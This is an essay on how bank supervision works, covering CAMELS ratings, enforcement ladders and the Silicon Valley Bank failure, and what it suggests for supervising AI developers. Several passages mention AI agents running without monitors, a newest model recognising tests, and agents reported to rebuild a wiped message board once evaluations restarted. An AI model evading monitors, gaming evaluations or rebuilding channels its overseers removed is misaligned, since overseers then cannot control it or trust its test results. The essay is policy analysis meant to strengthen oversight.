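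Private raters disagree, as federal and state examiners do. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. That month's *AI Safety Index* put Google DeepMind well ahead, with a C− to Meta's D. The two groups measured somewhat different things, so both could be right, but a company could choose which result to advertise.

### Rating a hypothetical developer

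A government supervisor with access to internal records could produce something closer to CAMELS. The following components and findings are invented for illustration. The developer uses thousands of AI agents in its own research, and examiners rate it on the bank scale:

| Component | What examiners find | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Outside testers got dangerous help in 2 of 50 attempts, and the company closed both gaps within a week | 2 |
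| Control of AI agents | Automated monitors cover all internal agents except those on one research cluster | 3 |
| Security | Few employees can reach the model weights, and a staged break-in failed | 2 |
| Quality of testing | Tests are thorough, but the newest model often recognizes them | 3 |
| Incident response | Staff investigated and explained every alert within two days | 2 |
| Management | Safety staff twice reported the unmonitored cluster; executives postponed the repair until after a product release and did not tell the board | 3 or 4 |

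The management rating depends most obviously on judgment. One examiner might give a 3 because the delay lasted only six weeks and nothing went wrong. Another might give a 4 because executives kept a known danger from the directors. Giving a 4 instead of a 3 would raise the average of the six ratings only from 2.5 to about 2.7. But if the supervisor followed the CAMELS convention, a 3 for management would still allow a composite of 2, while a 4 would normally mean a composite of 3 or worse.

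Examiners also have to judge how serious test results are. Two successes in 50 attempts may be tolerable if the testers learned something already in textbooks, but alarming if they got working instructions for a weapon. And if the model recognizes tests, examiners should have less confidence in both the safeguards and the control of agents, since part of the evidence for each comes from tests. Averaging the component ratings would hide this connection. It would also let good security offset the unmonitored cluster, even though keeping intruders out does nothing about agents already inside.

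If this supervisor copied the proposed CAMELS threshold, an examiner would have to show that postponing the repair had created a material risk. The executives would answer that nothing had happened, and nobody could calculate the probability that something would have. Banks often weaken gradually, so an examiner who waits for financial evidence may still have time to act, but an AI developer's first serious loss could be a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to give management more weight at AI developers than the banking agencies now want to give it at banks. An examiner at OpenAI, for instance, could have marked the company down in June for leaving the strange traffic unexplained.

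### What the rating could trigger

The closest parallel to losing "well managed" status would be losing the freedom to expand without permission. A developer with a composite rating of 3 might need the supervisor's approval before beginning a larger training run or using a substantially more capable model internally. With a rating of 4, it might have to reduce its use of agents until monitors covered all of them. Higher supervisory fees, the counterpart of higher insurance premiums, would probably matter little to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

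The more serious the consequences of a bad rating, the harder companies will fight it and the more reluctant examiners may be to give one. The Federal Reserve made its test for being well managed easier to pass after nearly half of the large banking firms had failed it. An AI supervisor with only half a dozen companies to rate would face similar pressure if it failed three of them, especially if those three were the country's leading developers.

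It would also be hard to tell whether the ratings were any good. Researchers can test CAMELS because the agencies have rated thousands of banks for decades and many of those banks have failed. With so few AI developers, a supervisor could go years without a catastrophe and learn little about whether the developers it rated 2 were safer than those it rated 3. It could at least test for consistency by having two teams rate the same developer separately, or by rotating examiners as the states and the federal government do with banks. If New York's new office and a federal agency both rated developers, researchers could also compare their ratings.

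### Whether the rating should be secret

CAMELS ratings go to a bank's directors and senior managers but not to the public. This secrecy protects examiners from public argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally cannot challenge their ratings publicly, so changes to the rating standards matter a great deal to them.

The main reason to keep bank ratings secret, the danger of a run, is much weaker for AI developers. Customers might leave a developer with a poor rating and investors might sell its shares, but neither would normally cause it to fail within days, and some of that pressure would be useful. People who have never seen the companies' internal records already publish scorecards on them. If the official ratings stayed secret, customers and lawmakers would have only these less informed grades.

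Some of the detail should still stay confidential, because staff might be less candid if it were published and thieves could use a poor security rating to choose which company to attack. A sensible compromise would be to publish the composite and management ratings after giving the developer a few months to correct the problems, and to withhold the security rating and the evidence behind it. The delay would have to be short, since a rating from before the last two models would be of little use in judging the current one. Developers would also need a way to appeal before publication, because a mistaken rating would be harder to undo once it was public.

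## How findings escalate from a letter to an order

A rating describes a bank's condition as a whole, but examiners pursue each weakness separately, normally starting with a letter. If the bank does not fix the problem, the agency can move by stages to a binding order, fines, the removal of managers and finally closure. The OCC's staff manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), says officials should intervene no more than reasonably necessary but can skip stages when a bank is in danger.

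### The steps at a US bank

| Step | Who decides | Does it bind the bank? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Examiners | No | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Examiners | The bank must act, but no court can enforce it | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Federal Reserve examiners | As for an MRA, but more urgent | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The agency and the bank's board, which both sign | No | No |
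| Formal or "written" agreement | The agency and the board, which both sign | A breach can lead to fines, but the OCC cannot enforce it in court | Yes |
| Cease-and-desist order | The agency, after a hearing unless the board consents | Yes | Yes |
| Fine, or removal of a manager | The agency | Yes | Yes |
| Closure | Usually the authority that chartered the bank | Yes | Yes |

An observation is only advice. Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can't ask the bank for a plan, track its response, or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it. They can still consider the weakness when they rate the bank.

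An MRA covers a single problem. The examiner explains its cause and possible consequences, says what the bank must achieve without prescribing how, and records who at the bank has promised to do it and by when. Examiners then normally check progress every quarter.

If the bank misses the deadline, or its fix doesn't work, the finding is past due and the OCC may propose a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum looks like a formal order but isn't legally binding. Banks have reason to comply because ignoring it strengthens the case for a formal order. Officials consider whether managers are willing and able to fix the problem, and they move faster against large or complex banks. If the bank has already engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice or seriously broken the law, the OCC generally goes straight to a cease-and-desist order.

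Besides requiring a bank to stop a practice, such an order can limit the bank's growth or make it sell assets, repay customers or hire qualified managers. Most boards consent. If a board refuses, the OCC files charges, an administrative law judge holds a hearing, and the Comptroller makes a final decision that the bank can appeal to a federal court. If the bank might fail before this process ends, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in court.

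The agencies can fine a bank or an individual for each day that serious misconduct continues. To remove a manager, they must separately prove misconduct, its effect and the manager's culpability, as Crowell notes. A willful breach of a cease-and-desist order is itself a ground for closing the bank.

The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that justified it, and gives the bank's board another 30 days to sign. Together these allow about seven months, on top of whatever time the bank already had to fix the original finding.

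### When falling capital forces the agency to act

Officials have much less discretion once a bank runs short of capital. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which sorts insured banks by several capital ratios and attaches consequences to each category. The main thresholds, using common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets for the first two, are:

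- Below 4.5%, a bank is undercapitalized. It must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and the law restricts its growth and dividends.
- Below 3%, it is significantly undercapitalized. The agency must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as making it raise capital, merge or replace its managers.
- When tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, the bank is critically undercapitalized, and the agency must normally close it within 90 days.

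Suppose a bank has $10 billion of risk-weighted assets and $500 million of common equity, a ratio of 5%. A $100 million loss would lower the ratio to about 4% and trigger the first group of restrictions, regardless of the examiners' opinion of the bank's managers.

This system responds late because capital falls only after a bank has recorded its losses. Silicon Valley Bank reported ample capital until it failed, so the mechanism never started. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers unrelated to capital. According to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023), the regulators considered the idea and did not adopt it. In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider such triggers. A trigger based on very rapid growth,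 for example, would act earlier but would also catch some healthy banks.

The OCC has discretion to set a higher capital minimum for an individual bank before the bank reaches these thresholds, for instance when its composite rating is 4 or worse. Officials who want to keep the higher minimum for more than 18 months must now justify it and get approval.

### Findings that led to too little

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concluded that examiners had identified many concerns there and at Signature Bank as early as 2018, but that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had issued no enforcement actions. GAO expected the two failures to cost the deposit insurance fund about $22.5 billion.

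Part of the problem was that the Federal Reserve's procedures often didn't make clear when a finding should become an enforcement action. GAO asked it to adopt measurable criteria, according to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024). Under the FDIC's procedures, examiners were to consider escalating a problem, and FDIC officials said they would change this to a requirement.

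GAO's first report started from two bank failures, and slow supervision looks worse in hindsight. Its second report, published in November and also titled *Bank Supervision* (2024), used a broader sample of documents from 60 institutions and interviews with 109 examiners. It found that FDIC managers had sometimes changed examiners' reports without consulting them. It also noted that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for corporate governance and risk management, and that this gap may have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank.

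The OCC has such standards, which give it a separate route to an order. If a bank fails to meet them, the OCC can send a notice of deficiency, and the bank generally has 30 days to submit a plan. If the plan is unacceptable or the bank doesn't carry it out, the OCC must order the bank to correct the problem. The OCC can use this route even when the bank has plenty of capital.

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse from 2018 to 2022 and identified 382 points for the bank to correct, according to its own account published in December 2023. It rated 113 of them high or critical risks. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. But scandals and losses continued until UBS took Credit Suisse over in March 2023.

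*Who Can Say No?* notes that FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest, which was withdrawing the license. Doing so would probably have caused the collapse FINMA was trying to prevent. The early OCC was in a similar position because it could do little to a bank except close it. FINMA also could not fine banks, and afterward it asked for that power and for rules holding senior managers personally accountable. It had an obvious interest in blaming its powers rather than how it used them. But it had identified more than one problem a week for five years, so a lack of information was not its main difficulty.

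### The cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the bank consented to a cease-and-desist order from the Federal Reserve. The order, a strong measure short of closure, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. Wells Fargo could keep lending, but it had to shrink one business to expand another. Its capital was well above the minimum, so prompt corrective action did not apply.

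The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. While it was in place, JPMorgan Chase, a larger rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion in assets. Unlike a one-time fine, the cap gave Wells Fargo's owners a reason to care about every month of delay.

Even so, the repairs took more than seven years. Either strong pressure could not make so large a bank change quickly, or the Federal Reserve was slow to accept that it had changed. The cap also limited useful lending, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

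### The new limits on findings

While GAO was asking for earlier and firmer action, the OCC and FDIC moved to restrict what examiners could demand. In October 2025 they proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" and to limit MRAs to violations of law and practices that threatened material financial harm. They received 36 comments and finalized the rule with few changes in August 2026. It took effect on November 2.

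The main dispute was over how probable the harm must be. Since 1966, courts had often relied on a definition from John Horne, who then chaired the agency that supervised savings and loans. It required only that the "possible consequences" of a practice include abnormal risk or loss. The agencies instead required that harm be "likely". In comments that the agencies summarized in the Federal Register (2026), opponents argued that by the time harm is likely it is often too late to prevent it, and that the requirement would stop agencies from acting on improbable but disastrous risks. Some supporters wanted "likely" to mean at least 51%. The agencies kept the word but refused to set a percentage.

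Suppose weak controls give a bank a 10% chance of a loss that would wipe out its capital. Under Horne's wording, an agency could call this unsafe. Under the new wording, because the loss isn't likely, the agency would have to argue that a 10% chance of failure is already a material risk to the insurance fund.

Examiners can issue an MRA on weaker evidence, when harm "could reasonably be expected". According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), failing to fix an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that ignored an MRA about foreseeable but unlikely harm could therefore face a non-binding memorandum of understanding, but not a cease-and-desist order on that ground alone. To issue an order, the OCC would have to use its separate route for violations of its standards.

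The agencies dropped the part of the proposal that would have applied the new definition to individuals, because one reckless lender at a very large bank could hardly threaten the whole bank and so might have escaped punishment. The agencies also say they will issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations of law, such as those that form a pattern or involve misconduct by insiders. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposes to write that distinction into its rules.

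The Federal Reserve's guidance limits MRAs and MRIAs to deficiencies with a "significant probability of significant harm". Crowell expects most findings to become observations that require no action. New York's banking department has announced no change, so its examiners may still write a formal finding where federal examiners would make only an observation.

### Pressure without an order

Critics of the old system pointed out that a bank that receives an MRA has no order to challenge in court. The American Action Forum, a policy group, argues that such informal findings often work as mandates. One commenter on the rule said that MRAs had moved decisions from public rule-making into private supervision of individual banks. A bank can appeal within the agency, but few do. The same agency rates the bank and may have to approve its next merger, and confidentiality prevents the bank from complaining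 in public. Wills concedes that so much discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions.

Supporters of supervision can reply that informal correction usually suits both sides. It is quicker and cheaper than litigation, and a public order over every weakness would alarm depositors. A bank that thinks the examiners are wrong can refuse to comply and make the agency prove its case at a hearing.

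The reply is convincing when the agency could eventually order what the examiner is asking for, since the bank is then only settling early. It is much weaker when an examiner presses for something the agency could never lawfully order. The new observations remove most of that pressure, but they also let banks ignore good advice. An AI supervisor could protect companies while giving up less. Because a developer faces no danger of a run, it could be allowed to publish a finding, except for security details, dispute it, and appeal quickly to someone outside the agency.

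### A ladder for AI developers

The powers that Wills proposes, from informal guidance to revoking a license, could form a similar series of escalating steps for AI. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, quotes a list of powers that also includes withdrawing a model already in use. *Who Can Say No?* supplies a time limit for each step.

These ideas fit together. Take again the hypothetical developer that left the AI agents on one research cluster unmonitored. The steps might look like this, with time limits chosen for illustration:

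| Step | What happens | Time limit | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | An examiner mentions the gap to the research team | None | Examiners learn that the agents can reach outside systems |
| Formal finding | A named executive must get the cluster monitored | 14 days | The deadline passes or the repair fails |
| Notice to the board | Directors must answer in writing, and the company may add no agents to the cluster | 7 days | The cluster is still unmonitored |
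| Public order | The company must shut down the cluster's agents until the supervisor has tested the monitors | Immediate, with an appeal decided within 10 days | The company disobeys, or the same gap appears elsewhere |
| Limits on models | The supervisor delays the next training run or release, requires changes, or withdraws a model | Until an independent review is complete | Repeated or deliberate breaches |
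| Loss of license | The company must stop frontier development | Until it qualifies again | |

The finding would become an order in 21 days, about a tenth of the OCC's seven months. The early restrictions would apply only to the cluster, as the Wells Fargo cap applied only to growth, so the supervisor could use them without shutting down the company. If the agents had already broken into an outside system, the supervisor should go straight to the order, as the OCC can issue a temporary order before a hearing.

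The bank procedures need at least two changes. OCC examiners must now close an MRA once the repair works, without waiting to see whether it lasts. *Who Can Say No?* reports that OpenAI engineers rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A supervisor of AI developers should therefore keep testing a repair for some time.

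An AI law should also change the standard of harm, so that a supervisor can act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. If the law copied the word "likely", a supervisor who believed that unmonitored agents had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe might have no power to stop them.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A supervisor that wants to stop the deployment of an open-weight model therefore needs to act before its release.

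*Who Can Say No?* adds rules to restrain the supervisor. The rules would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act and have someone else review them. That last rule responds to what GAO found, because a supervisor that left a finding open for years would at least have had to write down why.

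### Which trigger could be automatic

Capital works as an automatic trigger because every bank calculates it roughly the same way and a shortage makes failure more likely. No measure of an AI developer has both properties, but several narrower triggers are possible.

One measure is the share of agents that monitors cover. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, monitors 9,700 of them and must cover at least 99%. It would have to monitor more agents or shut down at least 203 of the 300 unmonitored ones. The developer and the supervisor could both check this arithmetic, but it wouldn't show whether the monitors notice anything important. OpenAI's engineers saw the suspicious traffic but didn't understand it for two months.

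Another trigger is a serious incident. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. A company should not be able to avoid a trigger by reading the definition narrowly. An incident trigger also has the same fault as a capital trigger, because it acts only after something has gone wrong.

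*Who Can Say No?* suggests that developers commit to a list of reviews they must finish before taking the next major step. It also proposes that every agent stop on a set date unless someone renews its permission. Under both proposals, work would pause if nobody acted, whereas now it continues. A developer could still write a list of easy reviews or renew permissions without examining the agents, so the supervisor would have to approve the list and check a sample of the renewals.

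The most practical automatic trigger is probably a missed deadline. For control failures, the OCC must already issue an order if a bank doesn't produce and carry out an acceptable plan. An AI law could likewise freeze the number of internal agents whenever a serious finding was overdue, and pause a test whenever an alert had gone unexplained for 14 days. Neither rule would require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. At OpenAI, a 14-day limit starting in May would have run out well before the July attack, provided that someone outside the team had to approve the explanation.

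Automatic consequences might make examiners reluctant to write findings, particularly if a freeze would cost the company a lot. Examiners might also set generous deadlines to avoid a confrontation. The freeze should therefore be narrow at first, and the supervisor's record of decisions not to act should include findings examiners considered and dropped.

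## Why supervisors did not stop Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors repeatedly decided not to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) before it failed on March 10, 2023. Federal Reserve examiners had for four years criticized how the bank managed its risks, but they first lowered its ratings less than seven months before it failed. They were still drafting an enforcement document on the day it closed.

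Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank reviewed what went wrong and published their account in April 2023. They caution in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they wrote it with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve also released many of its normally secret letters to the bank, so outsiders can study the case in unusual detail.

### Large deposits and long bonds

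SVB served technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups. Venture capital investors invested heavily in these companies in 2020 and 2021, and the companies deposited much of the money at SVB. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank's parent company grew by 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, while the banking industry grew by 29%. At the end of 2022, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at similar firms.

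SVB invested much of this money in long-term mortgage bonds issued by government agencies. Such bonds rarely default, but their market price falls when interest rates rise. The bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of two percentage points in market rates would cut their value by about 12%. SVB did not have to subtract such losses from its capital unless it sold the bonds. It reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but Tarullo notes that its equity would have been about minus $3 billion if its securities had been valued at market prices.

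The bank might still have survived if its customers had stayed. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank as rates rise, which can make up for losses on bonds. But start-ups were raising less money in 2022 and spending what they had, and customers with uninsured deposits had a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

SVB's managers mostly looked at how a change in rates would affect the bank's income over the next year. That made higher rates look like good news, because borrowers would pay more while many depositors would still earn nothing. A longer-term measure showed the danger:

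economic value of equity = present value of what the bank will receive − present value of what it will pay

Silicon Valley Bank had set a limit on how far a change in interest rates could reduce the economic value of its equity, and it had exceeded the limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the latest breach by assuming that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer.

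Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds with a duration of six years and $90 of deposits with an assumed duration of three. If rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about $6 and the present value of the deposits falls by about $2.70, leaving the bank $3.30 worse off. If the bank instead assumes a duration of five years for the deposits, their value falls by $4.50 and the calculated loss shrinks to $1.50, even though the bank holds the same bonds.

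Between March and July 2022, SVB also removed its hedges against rising rates. Its managers had begun to worry more about rates falling.

### Four years of warnings

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's banking department supervised SVB together. The Federal Reserve's review, particularly the chapter Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, describes these main warnings and responses:

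| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management needed "significant efforts" to meet official guidance | Kept the management rating at 2 |
| April 2020 | The risk department lacked the authority, tools and resources to test the bank's controls | Kept the management rating at 2 |
| May 2021 | Managers reacted to some problems instead of anticipating them | Kept management at 2 and liquidity at 1 |
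| November 2021 | The bank had basic weaknesses in its planning for a cash shortage | Issued six findings but postponed the next rating |
| May 2022 | The board's oversight, the risk program and internal audit all fell short | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The weaknesses in governance remained | Lowered the management and composite ratings to 3, then began planning a memorandum of understanding |
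| November 2022 | The bank's model had predicted rising interest income, but income fell | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and selling bonds to pay them could mean large losses | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | Staff named SVB to the Federal Reserve Board as a firm with "significant safety and soundness risks" | Took no clear action in response |

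The August 2022 downgrades were the first since 2017. One reason they took so long is that supervision had not kept up with the bank's rapid growth. Until 2021 the San Francisco Fed treated SVB as a regional bank and assigned it about eight people. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. A single examiner sometimes had two or three weeks to cover interest rates, the bond portfolio, liquidity and the bank's statistical models.

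In February 2021, SVB moved into the group for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, which face closer supervision and stricter standards. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisors had not prepared for the move, partly because senior officials did not want them to apply the stricter standards early. The old supervisory team stayed in charge until July to finish the annual ratings. The new team was supposed to have 20 people but had 15 in December 2022.

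The new examiners soon found the liquidity problems, and by November 2021 they were considering a rating of Deficient-1 for governance. But the old team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Supervisors in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence, so they put off the rating by six months and held another examination.

An examination in early 2022 led supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) to conclude that the bank's chief risk officer lacked the experience for such a large firm. The officer left in April, and SVB did not fill the post until December. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but decided not to because the bank was looking for a replacement. For about eight months, while interest rates rose rapidly, a committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, did the job. The supervisors may well have been right about the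 officer, but they did not require extra safeguards while the post was empty.

### The cash shortage and the unfinished memorandum

From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, as estimated by its own test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. The bank called the shortfall "operational" because it attributed the problem to its arrangements for turning assets into cash, and its supervisors used the same term. In October, SVB changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to review it in 2023 as part of an examination covering several banks.

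The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that SVB had apparently broken the 30-day rule and that supervisors should have ordered it to raise more cash immediately. Calling the shortfall operational should not have been reassuring, because a bank cannot pay its depositors with bonds it cannot quickly sell or borrow against, and SVB had this problem when the run came.

The August downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would take at least informal enforcement action. They began work on a memorandum of understanding, but lawyers and supervisors in San Francisco and Washington and California's banking department all had to agree on the text. Supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would find anything to add. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade.

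The non-binding memorandum might not have saved the bank even if supervisors had delivered it on time. The draft covered the board, risk management, technology, liquidity management, suppliers and internal audit, but did not list interest rate risk as a separate subject.

### The run and the two later failures

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers took this as a sign of distress. Many of them knew one another or shared investors, and they urged each other to withdraw their deposits.

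The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion, according to California regulators quoted in American Banker's *Silicon Valley Bank's old-fashioned failure highlights lingering risks*. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, or about $1.2 billion a day. SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. California closed the bank that morning.

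By then supervisors could do little. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it could not move its bonds quickly enough to use them as collateral. The reviewers thought better preparation would have made the failure more orderly but probably would not have prevented it.

Signature Bank in New York failed within days of SVB. It had also grown quickly and relied on large uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency firms. The FDIC, its federal supervisor, struggled to staff the team assigned to the bank and thought its examiners lacked some of the necessary skills. First Republic, which failed more than a month after SVB, had fewer uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates, though more of both than the average bank. Tarullo thinks it might have survived if the other two failures had not frightened its depositors. Its failure is therefore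 weaker evidence that it was badly supervised, but it shows how poor supervision of one bank can harm another.

### Weaker rules

A law passed in 2018 let the Federal Reserve relax its rules for banks of SVB's size. The Fed raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed SVB's move to the stricter group by at least three years. Banks that crossed the new threshold then had a long time to comply, so SVB would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024. Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina emphasize the rules in the title of their 2025 article, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*.

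The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* estimates that, under the old rules, SVB would have fallen short of the required amount of easily sold assets by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023, and would have had to address the shortfall. Its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower. That reduction is small compared with the $18 billion gap between the bank's reported equity and its value at market prices, because the old rules also ignored losses on bonds that a bank meant to hold to maturity. The estimates assume that SVB would have grown in the same way, although it might have stayed smaller to avoid the stricter requirements.

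The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the Federal Reserve's emphasis on the 2018 changes and instead blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own monetary tightening. Higher rates did cause the losses on SVB's bonds. But other banks faced the same rates, so higher rates explain the timing of SVB's failure better than why it was so exposed.

Supervisors did not enforce the rules they had, which is a stronger objection to blaming the rules. The 30-day liquidity requirement applied to SVB from July 2022, and the bank's own figures showed a shortfall. Stricter rules would have revealed the problem earlier and made it harder to explain away, but someone would still have had to act on it.

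### The demand for more evidence

Many of the supervisors interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove their conclusions more thoroughly than before, though no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum about its technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to set SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from staff in Washington, who also graded the San Francisco Fed's work.

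The bankregblog post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* observed that the review's most interesting conclusions were "also the most nebulous". That is fair because staff who had been slow to act had reason to blame the atmosphere, and nobody can measure how much an unwritten expectation affected them. But the postponed rating and the dropped memorandum are specific examples of its influence. Tarullo adds that the failings continued under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties, so replacing those leaders would not necessarily have solved the problem.

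Supervisors repeatedly waited for another examination before acting. They waited for the governance examination before downgrading SVB in 2022, and for the 2023 horizontal examination before reconsidering its liquidity. They had scheduled a full examination of interest rate risk for the third quarter of 2023. Each delay had a plausible reason, but the bank's condition worsened in the meantime.

Confidentiality also kept officials from acting. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that senior Federal Reserve officials discussed downgrading SVB and then considered removing its chief executive, Greg Becker, from the San Francisco Fed's board of directors. They decided against removing him because doing so might have revealed confidential information.

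### Process and financial risk

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest US banks, compared the examiners' work to management consulting. He wanted supervisors to focus their existing powers on the core financial risks that had brought SVB down.

The open findings give this view some support. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned technology, data or information security, six concerned liquidity management, and only one was specifically about interest rates. Examiners had noticed the breaches of SVB's interest rate limit in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on interest rates until November 2022. They also postponed the full interest rate examination to make time for governance and liquidity. In early 2023 they were still telling SVB about weaknesses in its liquidity management rather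 than about how little liquidity it had.

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General also found that supervisors had overlooked the main financial danger. The first finding of its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) was that the approach to supervising SVB as a regional bank had not evolved with the bank's risks. According to Tarullo, the Inspector General observed that supervisors seemed reassured by the high credit quality of SVB's bonds. Credit quality was the wrong thing to check, because a bond that is certain to pay in ten years can still sell before then for much less than its owner paid.

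The Federal Reserve's present leaders have adopted much of the banks' view. In a June 2025 speech that Tarullo cites, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said examiners should pay less attention to processes and documentation and more to material financial harm. Tarullo agrees that supervisors have sometimes made too much of minor procedural problems, but he calls the new policy "badly misguided". SVB's finances looked good in 2021, with strong profits, growing deposits and a liquidity rating of 1. The reviewers found that these results made examiners less willing to lower the bank's management rating.

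More attention to finances would have helped only if examiners had chosen the right measure. The criticism of management could have led them to it. Once they knew that SVB's risk department was weak, the natural next step was to ask which risks it was failing to control, and they would have found an answer in the bank's breach of its own limit.

If the 2023 horizontal examination had come sooner, it might also have helped examiners find the right measure. Supervisors were about to conclude from it that SVB's liquidity test was inadequate, and they estimated that up to $27 billion more could flow out of the bank within 30 days than SVB had assumed. According to Tarullo, Federal Reserve leaders have since required specific approval for every such examination.

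### Why Tarullo expects it to happen again

Tarullo thinks supervision will keep failing from time to time even under leaders who want it to be rigorous. The argument has six steps:

1. A bank's risks are hard to see, and many examiners lack the expertise to find the ones that the rules miss.
2. Outsiders cannot tell when examiners have missed something. A bank will complain if supervision is too strict, but nobody complains about a danger that nobody has noticed, and the damage may not appear for years.
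3. Agency leaders have a milder version of the same problem. They cannot follow what every examiner does each day, and the examiners know more about their banks than the leaders do.
4. The leaders therefore rely on procedures. They set priorities, which turn into checklists, and they decide how much evidence an examiner needs before taking formal action.
5. Following the checklist is the safest course for an examiner's career. If an examiner raises some other concern and a superior dismisses it, colleagues may take the examiner less seriously, and so may the bank.
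6. Examiners therefore tend to miss dangers that are not on the list. They may also write up small problems to show that they have covered what is on it, so supervision can be too strict and too lax at the same time.

An inspector general may criticize examiners by name or by office after a bank fails, but this prospect does not seem to make them bolder. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, and they generally answered that a failure is unlikely and distant, while annoying their superiors has immediate consequences. Tarullo admits that this evidence is unscientific, but the reasoning is easy to believe.

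Parts of the SVB record fit the argument well. Staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the SVB team's "superior ability". Outsiders did little better. SVB's bond losses were public, yet on March 1, 2023, only one of the 24 stock analysts covering the company recommended selling its shares.

The high standard of evidence and the fear of being overruled explain the postponed examination of SVB better than a gap in the checklist does, because interest rate risk was on the list. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that the group overseeing large banks put interest rate risk and deposit movements on a watch list in August 2022. A statistical model used in Washington had also indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB. Supervisors had identified the general danger and then postponed the examination of one of the banks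 most exposed to it.

Nobody outside the Federal Reserve can be sure why supervisors did not stop Silicon Valley Bank, because the published reviews contain little about staff discussions. An examiner may have warned about the bank and been overruled.

### Tarullo's survey of reforms

The most drastic reform would be to abolish supervision and rely on much stricter rules. Tarullo rejects this because capital requirements high enough to replace examiners would greatly reduce lending or drive it to firms outside the banking rules. He would consider a moderate increase in capital requirements, since the present ones are based on the assumption that supervision is more reliable than it is.

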